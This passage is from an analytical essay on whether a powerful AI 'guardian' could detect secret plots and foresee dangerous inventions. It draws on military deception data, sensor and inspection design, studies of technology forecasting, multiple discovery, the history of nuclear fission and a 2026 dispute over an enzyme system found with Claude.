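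The figure of nine in ten probably overstates how well deception works, because a collection of battles leaves out attacks that were called off. Suppose commanders plan 100 attacks that depend on deception, and the enemy discovers 40 of the plans in time for the commanders to call those attacks off. The other 60 go ahead, and 54 surprise the defender. A historian who studies only the battles will find that deception worked in 90 percent of cases, although it worked in only 54 percent of attempts.

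Historians also look harder for deception when the defender was surprised than when he was ready, and deception that nobody noticed may leave no record. Whaley usually knew the outcome of a battle when he judged whether the attacker had used deception, and this could have influenced him. Commanders with the resources for an elaborate deception may also be better prepared in other ways, so some of their surprises might have happened without it.

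Other errors would make Whaley's data understate how often deception succeeds. A deception that nobody discovered would look like bad luck for the defender and be missing from his data. The data also come from wars between armies, which have to move thousands of men and vehicles. A handful of plotters have much less to hide, so they may succeed more often. Whaley's evidence shows that deception often works against watchful enemies, but nobody can use it to calculate how often plotters would surprise a guardian.

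### What an observer can do about it

Sensors that the other side doesn't know about work well until the observer acts on what they reveal. During the Second World War, Britain read German codes and learned where supply ships were. Before an attack, it often sent an aircraft over the ships so that the Germans would think the aircraft had found them. Jeremiah similarly thought the United States had been right to use its evidence about India in 1995, but that it should then have looked for signs it had not revealed, and that it didn't have to disclose everything it knew.

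A guardian might invent sensors that no plotter could imagine, which would give it a great advantage at first. But the remaining plotters would learn something about its sensors from every arrest, and a guardian that had to prevent every catastrophe could not keep them secret by letting one happen. If the public had to approve the sensors, the plotters would hear about them that way too.

Using many independent sensors helps even if the other side knows about all of them. Suppose a plot has a 30 percent chance of setting off any one sensor, and each sensor gives a false alarm in 2 percent of innocent cases. If one alarm from any of ten sensors is enough to start an investigation, the system catches 97 percent of plots but raises a false alarm in 18 percent of innocent cases. If an investigation requires two alarms, the system catches 85 percent of plots and raises false alarms in only 1.6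 percent of innocent cases. But the plotters may find a precaution that defeats several sensors at once, such as staying off the telephone. If they defeat six, the two-alarm rule catches only about 35 percent of plots. Clark thinks India managed to hide its preparations for the 1998 nuclear tests partly because the Americans relied mainly on photographs.

Some signs are impossible to suppress. Volunteers in the brain-scanner experiment could not hide the signal that came before their movements, and a large nuclear explosion shakes the ground whatever its makers do. Seismic stations recorded India's tests of 11 May 1998, but Burr notes that outside stations did not register the two that India announced on 13 May. A seismic signal also comes too late to prevent the explosion. A guardian needs signs that are unavoidable and early. A nuclear weapons program usually produces some, but a small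 biological laboratory may produce none.

Random inspections, like random patrols, prevent the other side from planning around a timetable. The International Atomic Energy Agency carries out some inspections at short notice for this reason. Suppose a country needs 30 days of visible work to prepare a weapon, and inspectors have a 5 percent chance of visiting the site each day. The inspectors then have a 79 percent chance of arriving during the work. If the country shortens the visible work to three days, that chance falls to 14 percent. Inspectors also need to know where the site is and have permission to enter it. Satellites need no permission, but those over India followed predictable orbits, and AP reported that India could stop suspicious work while they passed overhead.

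More computing power would let a guardian read every photograph as it arrived, calculate which sensors overlap and choose the best random schedule, but it wouldn't reveal activity that the sensors can't reach.

Sensors hinder plotters even when they fail to detect them. India's engineers had to work at night, and Hamas had to give many of its fighters very little notice. Ukraine spent a year and a half on an attack that would be much harder to repeat, since Russian police began stopping and searching trucks afterwards. Hiding slows plots down, which leaves more time for something to go wrong. It can also keep plots small, because every extra participant might talk. But a state can put great effort into hiding, as the Soviet biological weapons program showed. Two or three people who trust each other and need only a few ordinary supplies may have to do little more than stay off the telephone.

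## The record of forecasting inventions

A plotter who invents a new method may not have to hide it, because nobody knows which signs to look for. To prepare for such a person, a guardian would have to foresee the invention. Karl Popper thought this was impossible. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) he attacked thinkers, Marxists among them, who claimed to know where history was heading. Mises Wire summarises his argument in three steps:

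1. The growth of human knowledge influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of knowledge by rational methods.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

Popper defended the second step by saying that if knowledge grows, we cannot know today what we will only know tomorrow. MacIntyre later illustrated this with a Stone Age conversation in which one person predicts that people will invent the wheel within ten years, and a friend asks what a wheel is. To answer, the forecaster has to describe a rim, spokes and an axle, and in doing so he invents the wheel. Its invention is then no longer a future event that he can predict.

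Popper's argument shows that nobody can describe an idea in full before having it, but a guardian could have the idea before other people do. If it thinks of a new poison on Monday, it can forecast on Tuesday that some chemist will probably think of the same poison within five years. The argument therefore limits the guardian's knowledge of its own future ideas more than its knowledge of other people's. To rule out surprises this way, however, the guardian would need to have every dangerous idea first, including ideas that people get from accidents and from experiments it has not done.

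A forecaster can also describe an invention by what it does. In 1945 a doctor could sensibly predict a polio vaccine without knowing how to make one. A patent office can predict roughly how many applications it will receive next year without knowing what is in them. Popper's argument therefore does not rule out forecasts of the rate, date and effects of inventions, and researchers have checked many old forecasts of this kind.

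### How old forecasts turned out

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by 2000. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight experts to rate each forecast on a five-point scale. He counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating fell in the top two grades. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, about 45 percent met this standard. The best-rated forecasts included satellite broadcasts to homes and widespread business use of computers, and the worst included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

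Kahn and Wiener were probably far too confident. They wrote that they would agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates on their main list of 100 innovations, which is ambiguous. But they gave odds as high as five to one in favour, or 83 percent, to innovations on a separate "less likely" list. Muehlhauser infers that they must have given each of the main 100 a higher probability than that.

Forecasts about computers and communication were about 80 percent correct, while forecasts in every other field were less than 50 percent correct. Albright suggested that computing was easier to forecast because its costs were already falling steadily in 1967. The scoring rule may also have helped, because a forecast that something would happen by 2000 counted as correct if it happened in 1985, so forecasters were not penalized for underestimating the pace of change. Kay (1998) argues in *The future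 is not what it used to be* that someone who projected the pace of the mid-1960s forward would have overestimated progress in transport, materials and medicine, and underestimated it only in electronics.

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon*, found a better record. They collected 81 forecasts about land warfare in 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, one of them a novel. For each forecast, ten senior US Army scientists judged whether a working system existed anywhere in the world. The average score was 0.76 out of 1. Forecasts about sensors, computing and communication averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for weapons, armour and vehicles.

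These results are less reassuring than they look. Kott and Perconti left out nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, which a guardian would worry about most. They turned hedged statements such as "possible, if research succeeds" into plain predictions. Their list also contains both a forecast that aircraft would carry laser weapons and a forecast that they would not, so one of the two had to be correct. Most importantly, they acknowledge that they did not count technologies that appeared by 2020 but that none of their sources had predicted.

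*Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* (Funk, 2017) examined 40 technologies that the magazine *Technology Review* named between 2001 and 2005, expecting them to have a profound effect on the economy. Funk found market data for 33, and by about 2015 only four of those had annual sales above $10 billion. He also found eight technologies above $10 billion that the magazine had missed, including smartphones, with sales of $400 billion, and cloud computing. The editors had certainly heard of mobile phones and remote computers, but they failed to foresee what companies would make of them.

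*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared American predictions with what happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Experts did hardly better than anyone else. Predictions about the effects of a technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. This matters for a guardian because the people who invent a tool are often not the people who work out how to do harm with it.

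### Whether, when, and who decides

Forecasters are much better at predicting whether something will happen than when. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) counted a forecast as successful only if its date was wrong by no more than 30 percent of the time between the forecast and the predicted date. An event forecast in 1990 for 2000, for example, had to happen between 1997 and 2003. Kott and Perconti report that, by this rule, 38 or 39 percent of forecasts for the next ten years succeeded, but only 14 percent of longer-range forecasts did.

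Part of the gap between 14 percent and Kott and Perconti's 76 percent comes from different rules for scoring forecasts. Suppose someone forecast in 1991 that armies would have a certain missile in 2020, and armies had it in 2005. Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as a success, but Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure because the missile came 15 years early and their rule allowed an error of less than nine years.

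Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, applied the 30 percent rule to 435 forecasts about technology, population and the economy from 16 documents. The success rate was 34 percent for forecasts ten years ahead, 33 percent for 11 to 20 years, and 36 percent for more than 20 years. The permitted error grows with the horizon, which may be why the success rate did not fall. Forecasts that extended a numerical trend succeeded 48 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for forecasts by groups of experts.

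The figure for experts depends almost entirely on one 1964 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. RAND had developed the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer a series of questionnaires and see one another's opinions between rounds (National Academies, *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies*, 2010). Some of the 1964 forecasts were so vague that they seemed to have come true already. One predicted that soldiers would have a light rocket weapon by 1984, although they had carried bazookas since 1942. Fye and colleagues, using a wider sample, found that experts were best at predicting whether an event would happen and numerical methods were best at predicting when.

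Who judges the predictions can matter more than the method. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has published hundreds of predictions. His business partner Peter Diamandis claimed that 86 percent of a list of 147 of them were right. The programmer Dan Luu checked the same list and put the figure at 7 percent.

| Forecasts | What counted as a hit | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's list | Diamandis's judgment, including "essentially correct" | 86% |
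| The same list | Luu's judgment | 7% |
| 81 military technologies | Average mark, with partial credit | 76% |
| The same 81 | At least half true | 81% |
| The same 81 | Research in this direction is still active and promising | 89% |

A group of judges with less at stake scored a different set of Kurzweil's predictions, and their result fell between Diamandis's and Luu's. In 1999 Kurzweil described the world of 2019, and 34 volunteers later scored 105 of his statements. Slashdot reported that they rated 12 percent true, 12 percent weakly true and 52 percent plainly false. But even careful judges cannot tell how hard the predictions were. Luu gives the economist Bryan Caplan 100 percent, largely because Caplan looks for people who have made rash predictions and bets against them.

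### Trends in cost

In 1936 Theodore Wright, an American aeronautical engineer, proposed that the cost of making an aeroplane falls by a fixed share each time the total number built doubles. This is *Wright's law*. If each doubling cuts the cost of a drone by 20 percent, and a drone costs $1,000 when a company has made 10,000, it will cost $800 after 20,000, $640 after 40,000 and $512 after 80,000. The cost after *x* units is *B* × *x*^(−*w*), where *B* is a constant and *w* sets how steeply the cost falls. For a 20 percent cut per doubling, *w* is about 0.32. Under a rival rule, which generalises *Moore's law* about computer chips, costs fall by a fixed share every year, however much anyone produces.

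Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested these and four other rules on 62 products, including beer, aluminium and transistors. They fitted each rule to the data up to an earlier year and compared its forecasts with the later costs. Wright's law did best and Moore's was close behind. The two gave similar forecasts because production usually grew at a steady rate. If total output grows by 26 percent a year, it doubles every three years, so a 20 percent cost reduction per doubling equals about 7 percent a year.

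A guardian that wanted to slow a dangerous technology would need to know which rule describes why costs fall. Limiting production of machines for assembling DNA would keep them expensive for longer if costs fall because people make more of the machines, but it would achieve little if costs simply fall with time. No amount of computing power can settle this from records in which production almost always grows. Cases in which production fell sharply would help, but Nagy and colleagues found few.

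Trend forecasts come with a realistic estimate of their error. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from household solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11. In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), Farmer and Lafond modeled each year's change in cost as a steady trend plus a random shock. For 53 technologies, this model correctly described how forecast errors grow over time.

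Trend models also seem to predict costs more accurately than experts do. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes a comparison on six energy technologies in which both predicted slower falls in cost than occurred. According to *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, the trend models were more accurate.

A forecaster can extend a cost trend only for a product that already exists. Nagy and colleagues needed at least ten unbroken years of cost and production figures, which excluded everything new and most things that people tried and gave up. Once someone has thought of a new design, a forecaster can ask experts how complex it is and how much it has to vary from place to place, then use the cost trend of similar older products. The geothermal study reports that this method worked well when researchers checked it against the past costs of solar and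 wind power.

Ukraine's attack on the Russian air bases shows the difference. A Russian analyst could have predicted from the falling price of small drones that Ukraine would soon be able to afford a hundred for one operation, but could not have predicted from prices that it would launch them from wooden cabins on trucks.

### Gas, radar and Sputnik

Military historians use the term *technological surprise* for an advantage that one side gains from a technology the other did not expect or was not ready for. Often the technology was not new.

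On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened nearly 6,000 cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas to the French lines. Many defenders died and others fled, leaving a gap several kilometres wide. Factories had used chlorine for decades, and in 1899 European governments had feared poison gas enough to ban shells that spread it. The French also had a specific warning about a week before the attack, when a German deserter described the cylinders and showed his captors a simple mask. A French general, Edmond Ferry, passed the warning on, but his superiors dismissed it. The warning looked false because several quiet days passed while the Germans waited for the right wind.

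A guardian that took the deserter seriously could have told the soldiers to breathe through wet cloth, which gave some protection. It would have needed hardly any computing power. The German commanders also failed to foresee how well the gas would work and did not have enough reserves ready to exploit the gap.

Radar in the Atlantic is closer to the case Popper had in mind. In early 1943 Allied aircraft began to surprise German submarines on the surface. The submarines carried receivers meant to detect radar, but these were designed for waves about a metre and a half long. The new British sets used waves of about ten centimetres, produced by a device that two physicists in Birmingham had built in 1940. German experts had thought such short waves impractical for radar. In February 1943 the Germans recovered one of the sets from a bomber that had crashed near Rotterdam, but their navy spent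 months on other explanations, including the theory that its own receivers were giving the submarines away.

Better reasoning about physics could have made a real difference in this case. The German experts could describe radar with shorter waves but wrongly concluded that nobody could make it work. A guardian able to simulate electronic devices accurately would probably have found that it was feasible, and might have designed a detector in advance.

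When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957, the American public was astonished, but American officials had much less reason to be. Both countries had announced plans for a satellite in the summer of 1955. In March 1957 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could put one into orbit that year, and a few months later a Soviet magazine told radio amateurs which frequencies to listen to. RAND's engineers had even predicted the public reaction in 1946, when they said the first satellite would have an effect on the world comparable to that of the atomic bomb. President Dwight Eisenhower's administration did not think it important to be first.

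These three cases suggest that governments more often ignore a technology than fail to imagine it. This may happen less often than the cases suggest, because warnings are easy to pick out in hindsight and an inventor working alone would leave fewer of them than an army does.

### Forecasts of AI progress

People have predicted AI for as long as they have tried to build it. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI*, found that both experts and non-experts most often expected it 15 to 25 years after they made their prediction. Researchers' predictions are still unstable. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, the median date for an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before.

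Benchmarks make better tests, since everyone can agree on the score. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of how well programs would do on MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions. The forecasters expected the best program to solve about 13 percent of the problems by June 2022. At the end of that month Google announced that its model Minerva had solved 50 percent.

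The superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament on long-term dangers also made forecasts about AI, which the Forecasting Research Institute has since scored. The superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Both groups also gave low probabilities to the scores AI had reached by then on three benchmarks. For the score on MATH, one of the three, the superforecasters gave 9 percent and the experts 21 percent.

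Popper's argument doesn't explain these errors, because the forecasters knew exactly what a gold medal was and misjudged how fast progress would be. On MATH, the trend before 2022 was short and nearly flat, and Minerva did not just continue it. Google had trained the model on scientific papers, had it write out its reasoning several times, and used the most common answer. A forecaster who expected only larger versions of the same models would have missed the effect of combining such methods.

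Later forecasts of AI progress have erred in both directions. Forecasters surveyed by AI Digest around the start of 2025 expected the best program to solve nearly 90 percent of tasks on a well-known programming benchmark by the end of the year, but the best result was about 81 percent. The same forecasters underestimated the combined revenue of three leading AI companies by about half. The AI Futures Project, which published a scenario of very fast progress in April 2025, graded its own predictions in early 2026 and judged that measurable progress had run at about two-thirds of the predicted speed.

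### Predicting the results of research

If an AI could predict the results of experiments, it could learn what an inventor would discover before the inventor did the work. In a 2024 study, Xiaoliang Luo, Bradley Love and colleagues tested how well language models could predict results in neuroscience. They took summaries of recent papers and made a second version of each with a different but plausible result. Language models picked the real version 81 percent of the time on average, and 171 neuroscientists picked it 63 percent of the time. Guessing would have been right half the time.

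Luke Hewitt, Robb Willer and colleagues ran a similar test in social science. They asked GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, to predict the results of 70 survey experiments in the United States, most of which tested how a message changed people's opinions. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured effects. The correlation was just as high for studies that were still unpublished when the model's training ended, so it was not simply reproducing results from its training data. However, it overestimated the size of the effects. Newer models would presumably do better on both tests.

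In each of these tests a researcher had already thought of the experiment, and the model only had to judge how it came out. A guardian would also have to think of the possibilities. Suppose it thinks of 10,000 new ways to cause a catastrophe, ten of which would work, and judges each one correctly 81 percent of the time. It would flag about eight of the ten, along with about 1,900 that would not work. More computing power might lengthen the list and make the judgments more accurate. But for some entries the only way to be sure would be to build the weapon and try it, which would create the danger the guardian was trying to foresee.

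## What simultaneous invention shows about predictability

A guardian could list dangerous ideas more easily if most inventors' ideas could also have occurred to someone else. In a *multiple discovery*, or *multiple*, two or more people or groups independently make the same discovery or invention. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace had each worked out natural selection by 1858. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed telephone designs at the US patent office on 14 February 1876. If several people reach an idea at about the same time, a well-informed observer might have reached it too.

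### Counting multiples

*Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 inventions and discoveries that several people made independently at about the same time. The sociologists Robert Merton and Elinor Barber later studied 264 such cases, known as multiples, of which 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three, and two had nine. *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (Merton, 1963) notes that people, including Macaulay, Engels and Einstein, had repeatedly rediscovered the importance of multiples.

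In 2012 the American law professor Mark Lemley reviewed the histories of famous inventions, including the light bulb and the aeroplane, and concluded that two or more teams had independently made almost all of them at nearly the same time. In an earlier study of American patent lawsuits, he and Christopher Cotropia found that only about 11 percent of complaints accused the defendant of copying, and that courts found copying in fewer than 2 percent of cases. Most defendants may therefore have developed the technology themselves. But a patent owner can win without proving copying, so some owners who suspected copying may not have mentioned it.

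Lists of famous cases can't show how common simultaneous discoveries are, because their compilers went looking for them. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* describes a better count by the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein. Biologists who work out the shape of a protein usually deposit their model in an archive that keeps it confidential until publication. Hill and Stein could therefore identify teams working on nearly the same protein without relying on which teams published. They found independent multiple discovery for 2.9 percent of proteins, close to a figure that the sociologist Warren Hagstrom reported in 1974. Michaël Bikard, who studies innovation, wrote a program that searches for pairs of papers published at about the same time that later authors repeatedly cite together. It can cover whole fields, but it misses any discovery that later authors credited to only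 one team.

Lemley's "almost all" and Hill and Stein's 2.9 percent do not necessarily conflict. Many teams compete to solve famous problems, and historians search harder for forgotten rivals of a famous inventor, while biologists can spread out across thousands of proteins. A guardian would presumably care about both kinds of invention, since a dangerous idea could come from a crowded race or an obscure area of biology.

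### From several discoverers to a well-informed observer

The argument from multiples to predictability goes roughly like this:

1. Several people had the idea without learning it from one another.
2. None of them therefore needed knowledge that only one of them had. The published science, the tools of the time and a problem that many people had noticed were enough.
3. An observer with the same knowledge and at least the same ability could also have had the idea.

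The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2010) goes further, suggesting that if discoveries really are inevitable, rerunning history would produce much the same inventions in much the same order. Merton's view of genius also seems encouraging for a guardian. He thought that other scientists would eventually have made a great scientist's discoveries, but that it would have taken a considerable number of them. A superintelligence might then be able to make a whole profession's discoveries early and by itself.

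But an observer could have come up with an idea without knowing in advance which idea to look for. Ogburn and Thomas thought that inventions were inevitable once the conditions were in place but could not be known in advance. Merton warned that we usually know who made a discovery but not how many others worked on the same problem and failed. He wrote that if a government funded only one or two groups to work on a problem, the discovery might be far from inevitable, at least for a while.

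### Multiples by chance

Suppose 100 teams look for something and each has an independent 1 percent chance of finding it. There is about a 37 percent chance that none of them succeeds, a 37 percent chance that exactly one does, and a 26 percent chance that two or more do. If many possible discoveries had these odds, multiples would be common even though more than a third of the possible discoveries were never made. These probabilities approximately follow a *Poisson distribution* with a mean of 1, which describes how often something happens when there are many chances and each is small.

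In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price pointed out that the distribution fits Merton and Barber's list well. The table shows the distribution's predictions for 1,000 possible discoveries.

| Independent discoverers | Expected discoveries | Merton and Barber's list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 368 | unknown |
| 1 | 368 | not counted |
| 2 | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 |
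| 6 or more | 1 | 11 |

The psychologist Dean Simonton developed this into a theory of scientific creativity, in which discoveries come mainly from chance combinations of ideas. Logic, genius and the spirit of the time matter mostly because they help or limit those combinations. In 1979 he fitted a Poisson distribution to 579 multiples and got a mean of about 0.8 discoverers per possible discovery, which implies that about 45 percent of possible discoveries are never made.

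Neither 37 nor 45 percent is a measurement, because nobody can count discoveries that were never made. The result depends heavily on the mean. A mean of about 0.06 would make 2.9 percent of discoveries multiples, as in Hill and Stein's data, but 94 percent of possible discoveries would then never happen. That is hard to believe of proteins, and the model probably fails there because teams drop a project once a rival publishes. The mean also grows with time. If the 100 teams kept trying for five times as long with the same chances, the share of discoveries left unmade would fall from 37 percent to less than 1 percent.

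The last row of the table suggests another weakness. Merton and Barber found 11 discoveries with six or more discoverers, where the distribution predicts about one. Historians may have looked harder for rivals in those cases, but some discoveries were probably much easier to make than others. Suppose half of all possible inventions are ripe, with an average of three discoverers each, and the other half depend on luck, with an average of 0.3. About 80 percent of the ripe inventions would then be multiples, compared with 4 percent of the lucky ones, so about 96 percent of multiples would be ripe inventions.

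Simonton's model therefore refutes the general claim that simultaneous inventions prove inevitability. A particular case can still be good evidence that conditions were ripe for the invention, but that evidence is available only after two people have made the invention.

### What the lists leave out

A list of multiples depends on what its author counts as the same discovery. The economist Jacob Schmookler objected that Ogburn and Thomas often put different inventions under one general name. Two people may both have built a "steamboat", but with different engines, hulls and paddles, and only one of the boats may have been useful. Such differences could be decisive for a guardian, since a filter that stops one poison gas may not stop another with the same purpose.

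Independent discoverers may also share influences other than published science. Darwin and Wallace both said that Thomas Malthus's essay on population had helped them arrive at the idea of natural selection. An observer who had read Malthus would have had the same help, so this kind of shared influence supports the argument. The argument fails if one discoverer heard a rumour of the other's success, because knowing that something is possible makes it easier to find.

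Conversely, the lists miss discoveries that several people would have made given time, because most rivals stop once somebody publishes. *Classics in Historiography of Science* describes how other scientists later made many of the discoveries that Henry Cavendish left unpublished when he died. Merton concluded that all discoveries are multiples in principle, and that the ones made only once are what need explaining. This is difficult to test, because a discovery that others would have made within a year looks the same in the record as one that nobody else would have made for a century.

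Published ideas can also go unnoticed. Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, and three botanists reported similar results in 1900, although historians disagree about how much each had worked out before reading Mendel. A guardian that read every journal could have learned genetics more than thirty years before most biologists did, because it would have needed only reasoning to see the paper's value.

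### Nuclear fission, 1933–1939

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist in Britain, told a scientific meeting that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". He was right about the methods of the time. Physicists were firing protons at atoms, and so few protons hit a nucleus that the experiments used far more energy than they released.

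Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany, read about the speech in London. He later said he was crossing a street when he thought of a way round the problem. A neutron has no electric charge, so it enters a nucleus easily. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the two would produce four, then eight, and the reaction would spread by itself. He applied for patents in 1934 and later assigned one to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. But he didn't know which element would work. He first suspected beryllium, then indium, and could not raise the money to test all the elements.

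The right element was uranium, and several laboratories were already working on it:

- In 1934 Enrico Fermi's group in Rome fired neutrons at uranium and thought they had probably made a new, heavier element. The German chemist Ida Noddack replied that the nucleus might have broken into several large pieces. She did no experiment to test this, and physicists ignored her.
- The Rome group later covered its uranium with foil to block the natural radiation. The foil also blocked the fragments that would have revealed the splitting.
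- In 1938 Irène Joliot-Curie and Pavle Savić in Paris found a product that behaved much like lanthanum, an element little more than half as heavy as uranium. They did not conclude that the uranium had split.

That December Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin proved that neutrons had turned uranium into barium, a much lighter element. In the same week Szilard, discouraged by his failures with indium, wrote to the Admiralty that it might as well drop his patent. He withdrew the letter when he heard about the Berlin result. Over Christmas Lise Meitner, Hahn's former colleague, and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the nucleus had split, and they named the process fission. Frisch detected the fragments on 13 January 1939. Niels Bohr announced the news in Washington on 26 January, and several American laboratories confirmed it within about a week.

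Those confirmations were not multiples, because the physicists knew what to look for, but they show that the equipment had been ready and only the idea was missing. There was probably a hidden multiple as well, since Philip Abelson in California was already using X-rays to identify the products and would presumably have found the answer himself. The next discovery, that fission releases extra neutrons, was a real multiple. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris and two groups in New York, one of which included Szilard, had each made it by the spring of 1939.

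In 1933 a guardian could have stated Szilard's condition, but it would have had no evidence that any element met it. In 1934 it could have foreseen much more by reasoning from published work. Measurements of atomic masses implied that uranium would release a great deal of energy if it split in two, and Noddack had suggested that it might have split already. A guardian that took both seriously could have asked a chemist to look for lighter elements, which might have advanced the discovery of fission by four years.

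In 1934 nobody understood the forces inside a nucleus well enough to calculate how many neutrons each fission releases, so physicists had to measure the number. If the average had been below one, a chain reaction, and therefore a bomb, would have been impossible. By February 1939 a guardian could safely have forecast that several groups would make the measurement within months.

### An enzyme system that two groups claim

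Historians can at least read the letters of the physicists of 1939. A dispute that began in September 2026 shows that it can be hard to establish whether people worked independently, even when everyone involved can answer questions.

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that its AI model, Claude, had found the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defense system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 copies of Claude searched a DNA database for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for reverse transcriptase, a type of enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, and picked 20 to examine more closely. One of these, from viruses that infect bacteria, sits beside a string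 of repeated DNA.

Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues describe a partner gene and repeats of about 200 DNA letters each in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that earlier studies had identified the enzyme. Anthropic claimed to be the first to identify the features surrounding it, whose function nobody yet knows.

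Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had just finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said that his unpublished research described "essentially the same finding". The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, relaying a New York Times report, says he claims to have discovered the enzymes in 2022. He also says his group identified the related RNA more than a year ago, from the same experimental data that Anthropic says its program found by itself. He had used Claude for three years and uploaded drafts of his dissertation. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication on the system, that it does not train Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists cannot see them.

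In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Mestre concedes he cannot show that Anthropic took his work. He thinks information about it may have reached the model, but finds it more plausible that Anthropic's scientists contributed more knowledge and direction than the word "autonomous" suggests. Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas, notes that groups often converge on the same result and that the lead author used to work in the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR.

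If the two groups worked independently, this is a multiple, and it shows that anyone who searched patiently enough could have found the evidence in public data. If Mestre's drafts influenced the model, there was only one discovery. If Anthropic's experts steered the search, the groups may still have been independent, but the case is weaker evidence of what a program can find without them. Yoon and colleagues say that the program's own records show how it found the repeats in the DNA. Such records could reveal a copied answer, but they can't show everything that shaped the model during training. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a team at Stanford University had independently described a comparable but distinct system, so there may be one, two or three discoverers, depending on what counts as the same system.

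A guardian could learn of coming inventions without predicting them if researchers discussed their unpublished work with it. But The Insider reports that Mestre is winding down his projects with Claude and moving to other AI models. Suspicion was enough to make him, a doctoral student, stop sharing, and someone designing a weapon would be warier.

### What, when, who and for what purpose

Multiples most strongly support forecasts of what will be invented. They show that the ingredients of an invention are often available to many people, and a forecaster who had the idea first would avoid Popper's argument about future knowledge. More computing power should help here, as it apparently did in the search for enzymes. If the guardian and everybody else looked for the same inventions by similar methods, and the guardian did nine times as much research as all the others together, it would be first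 about nine times in ten. But its chance of being first with all of ten dangerous inventions would be only 35 percent. To raise that to 95 percent, it would have to do almost 200 times as much research as everybody else. It would also need laboratories, since physicists learned how many neutrons uranium releases by experiment rather than calculation.

The timing of an invention is harder to predict. Suppose ten laboratories each have a 2 percent chance a year of making a certain invention. The average wait is about five years, but it could easily be three months or fifteen years. The guardian could know these probabilities exactly and still not know whether to prepare this year. Szilard came close to giving up on the chain reaction in the same week as the discovery that made it possible.

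Predicting who will make an invention is even harder when many people could make it, since each of the ten laboratories has a one-in-ten chance of being first. Stopping one of them would delay the invention by only about seven months on average. A guardian therefore benefits more from defenses against the invention than from suspicions about any one inventor.

Lists of multiples contain almost no evidence about how ideas are used, because they record only who had them. Hahn and Strassmann discovered fission while studying the chemistry of uranium, with no weapon in mind. Within about two years, governments in Germany, Britain, the United States, the Soviet Union and Japan had scientists looking into nuclear weapons. Only the United States, with British help, built one during the war, and the Soviet bomb of 1949 was not an independent invention, since spies had supplied much of the design.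 Germany had started early, but in 1941 one of its physicists tested impure graphite and wrongly concluded that graphite was unsuitable for a reactor. Nobody could have predicted that mistake in 1939 from knowing which countries understood fission.
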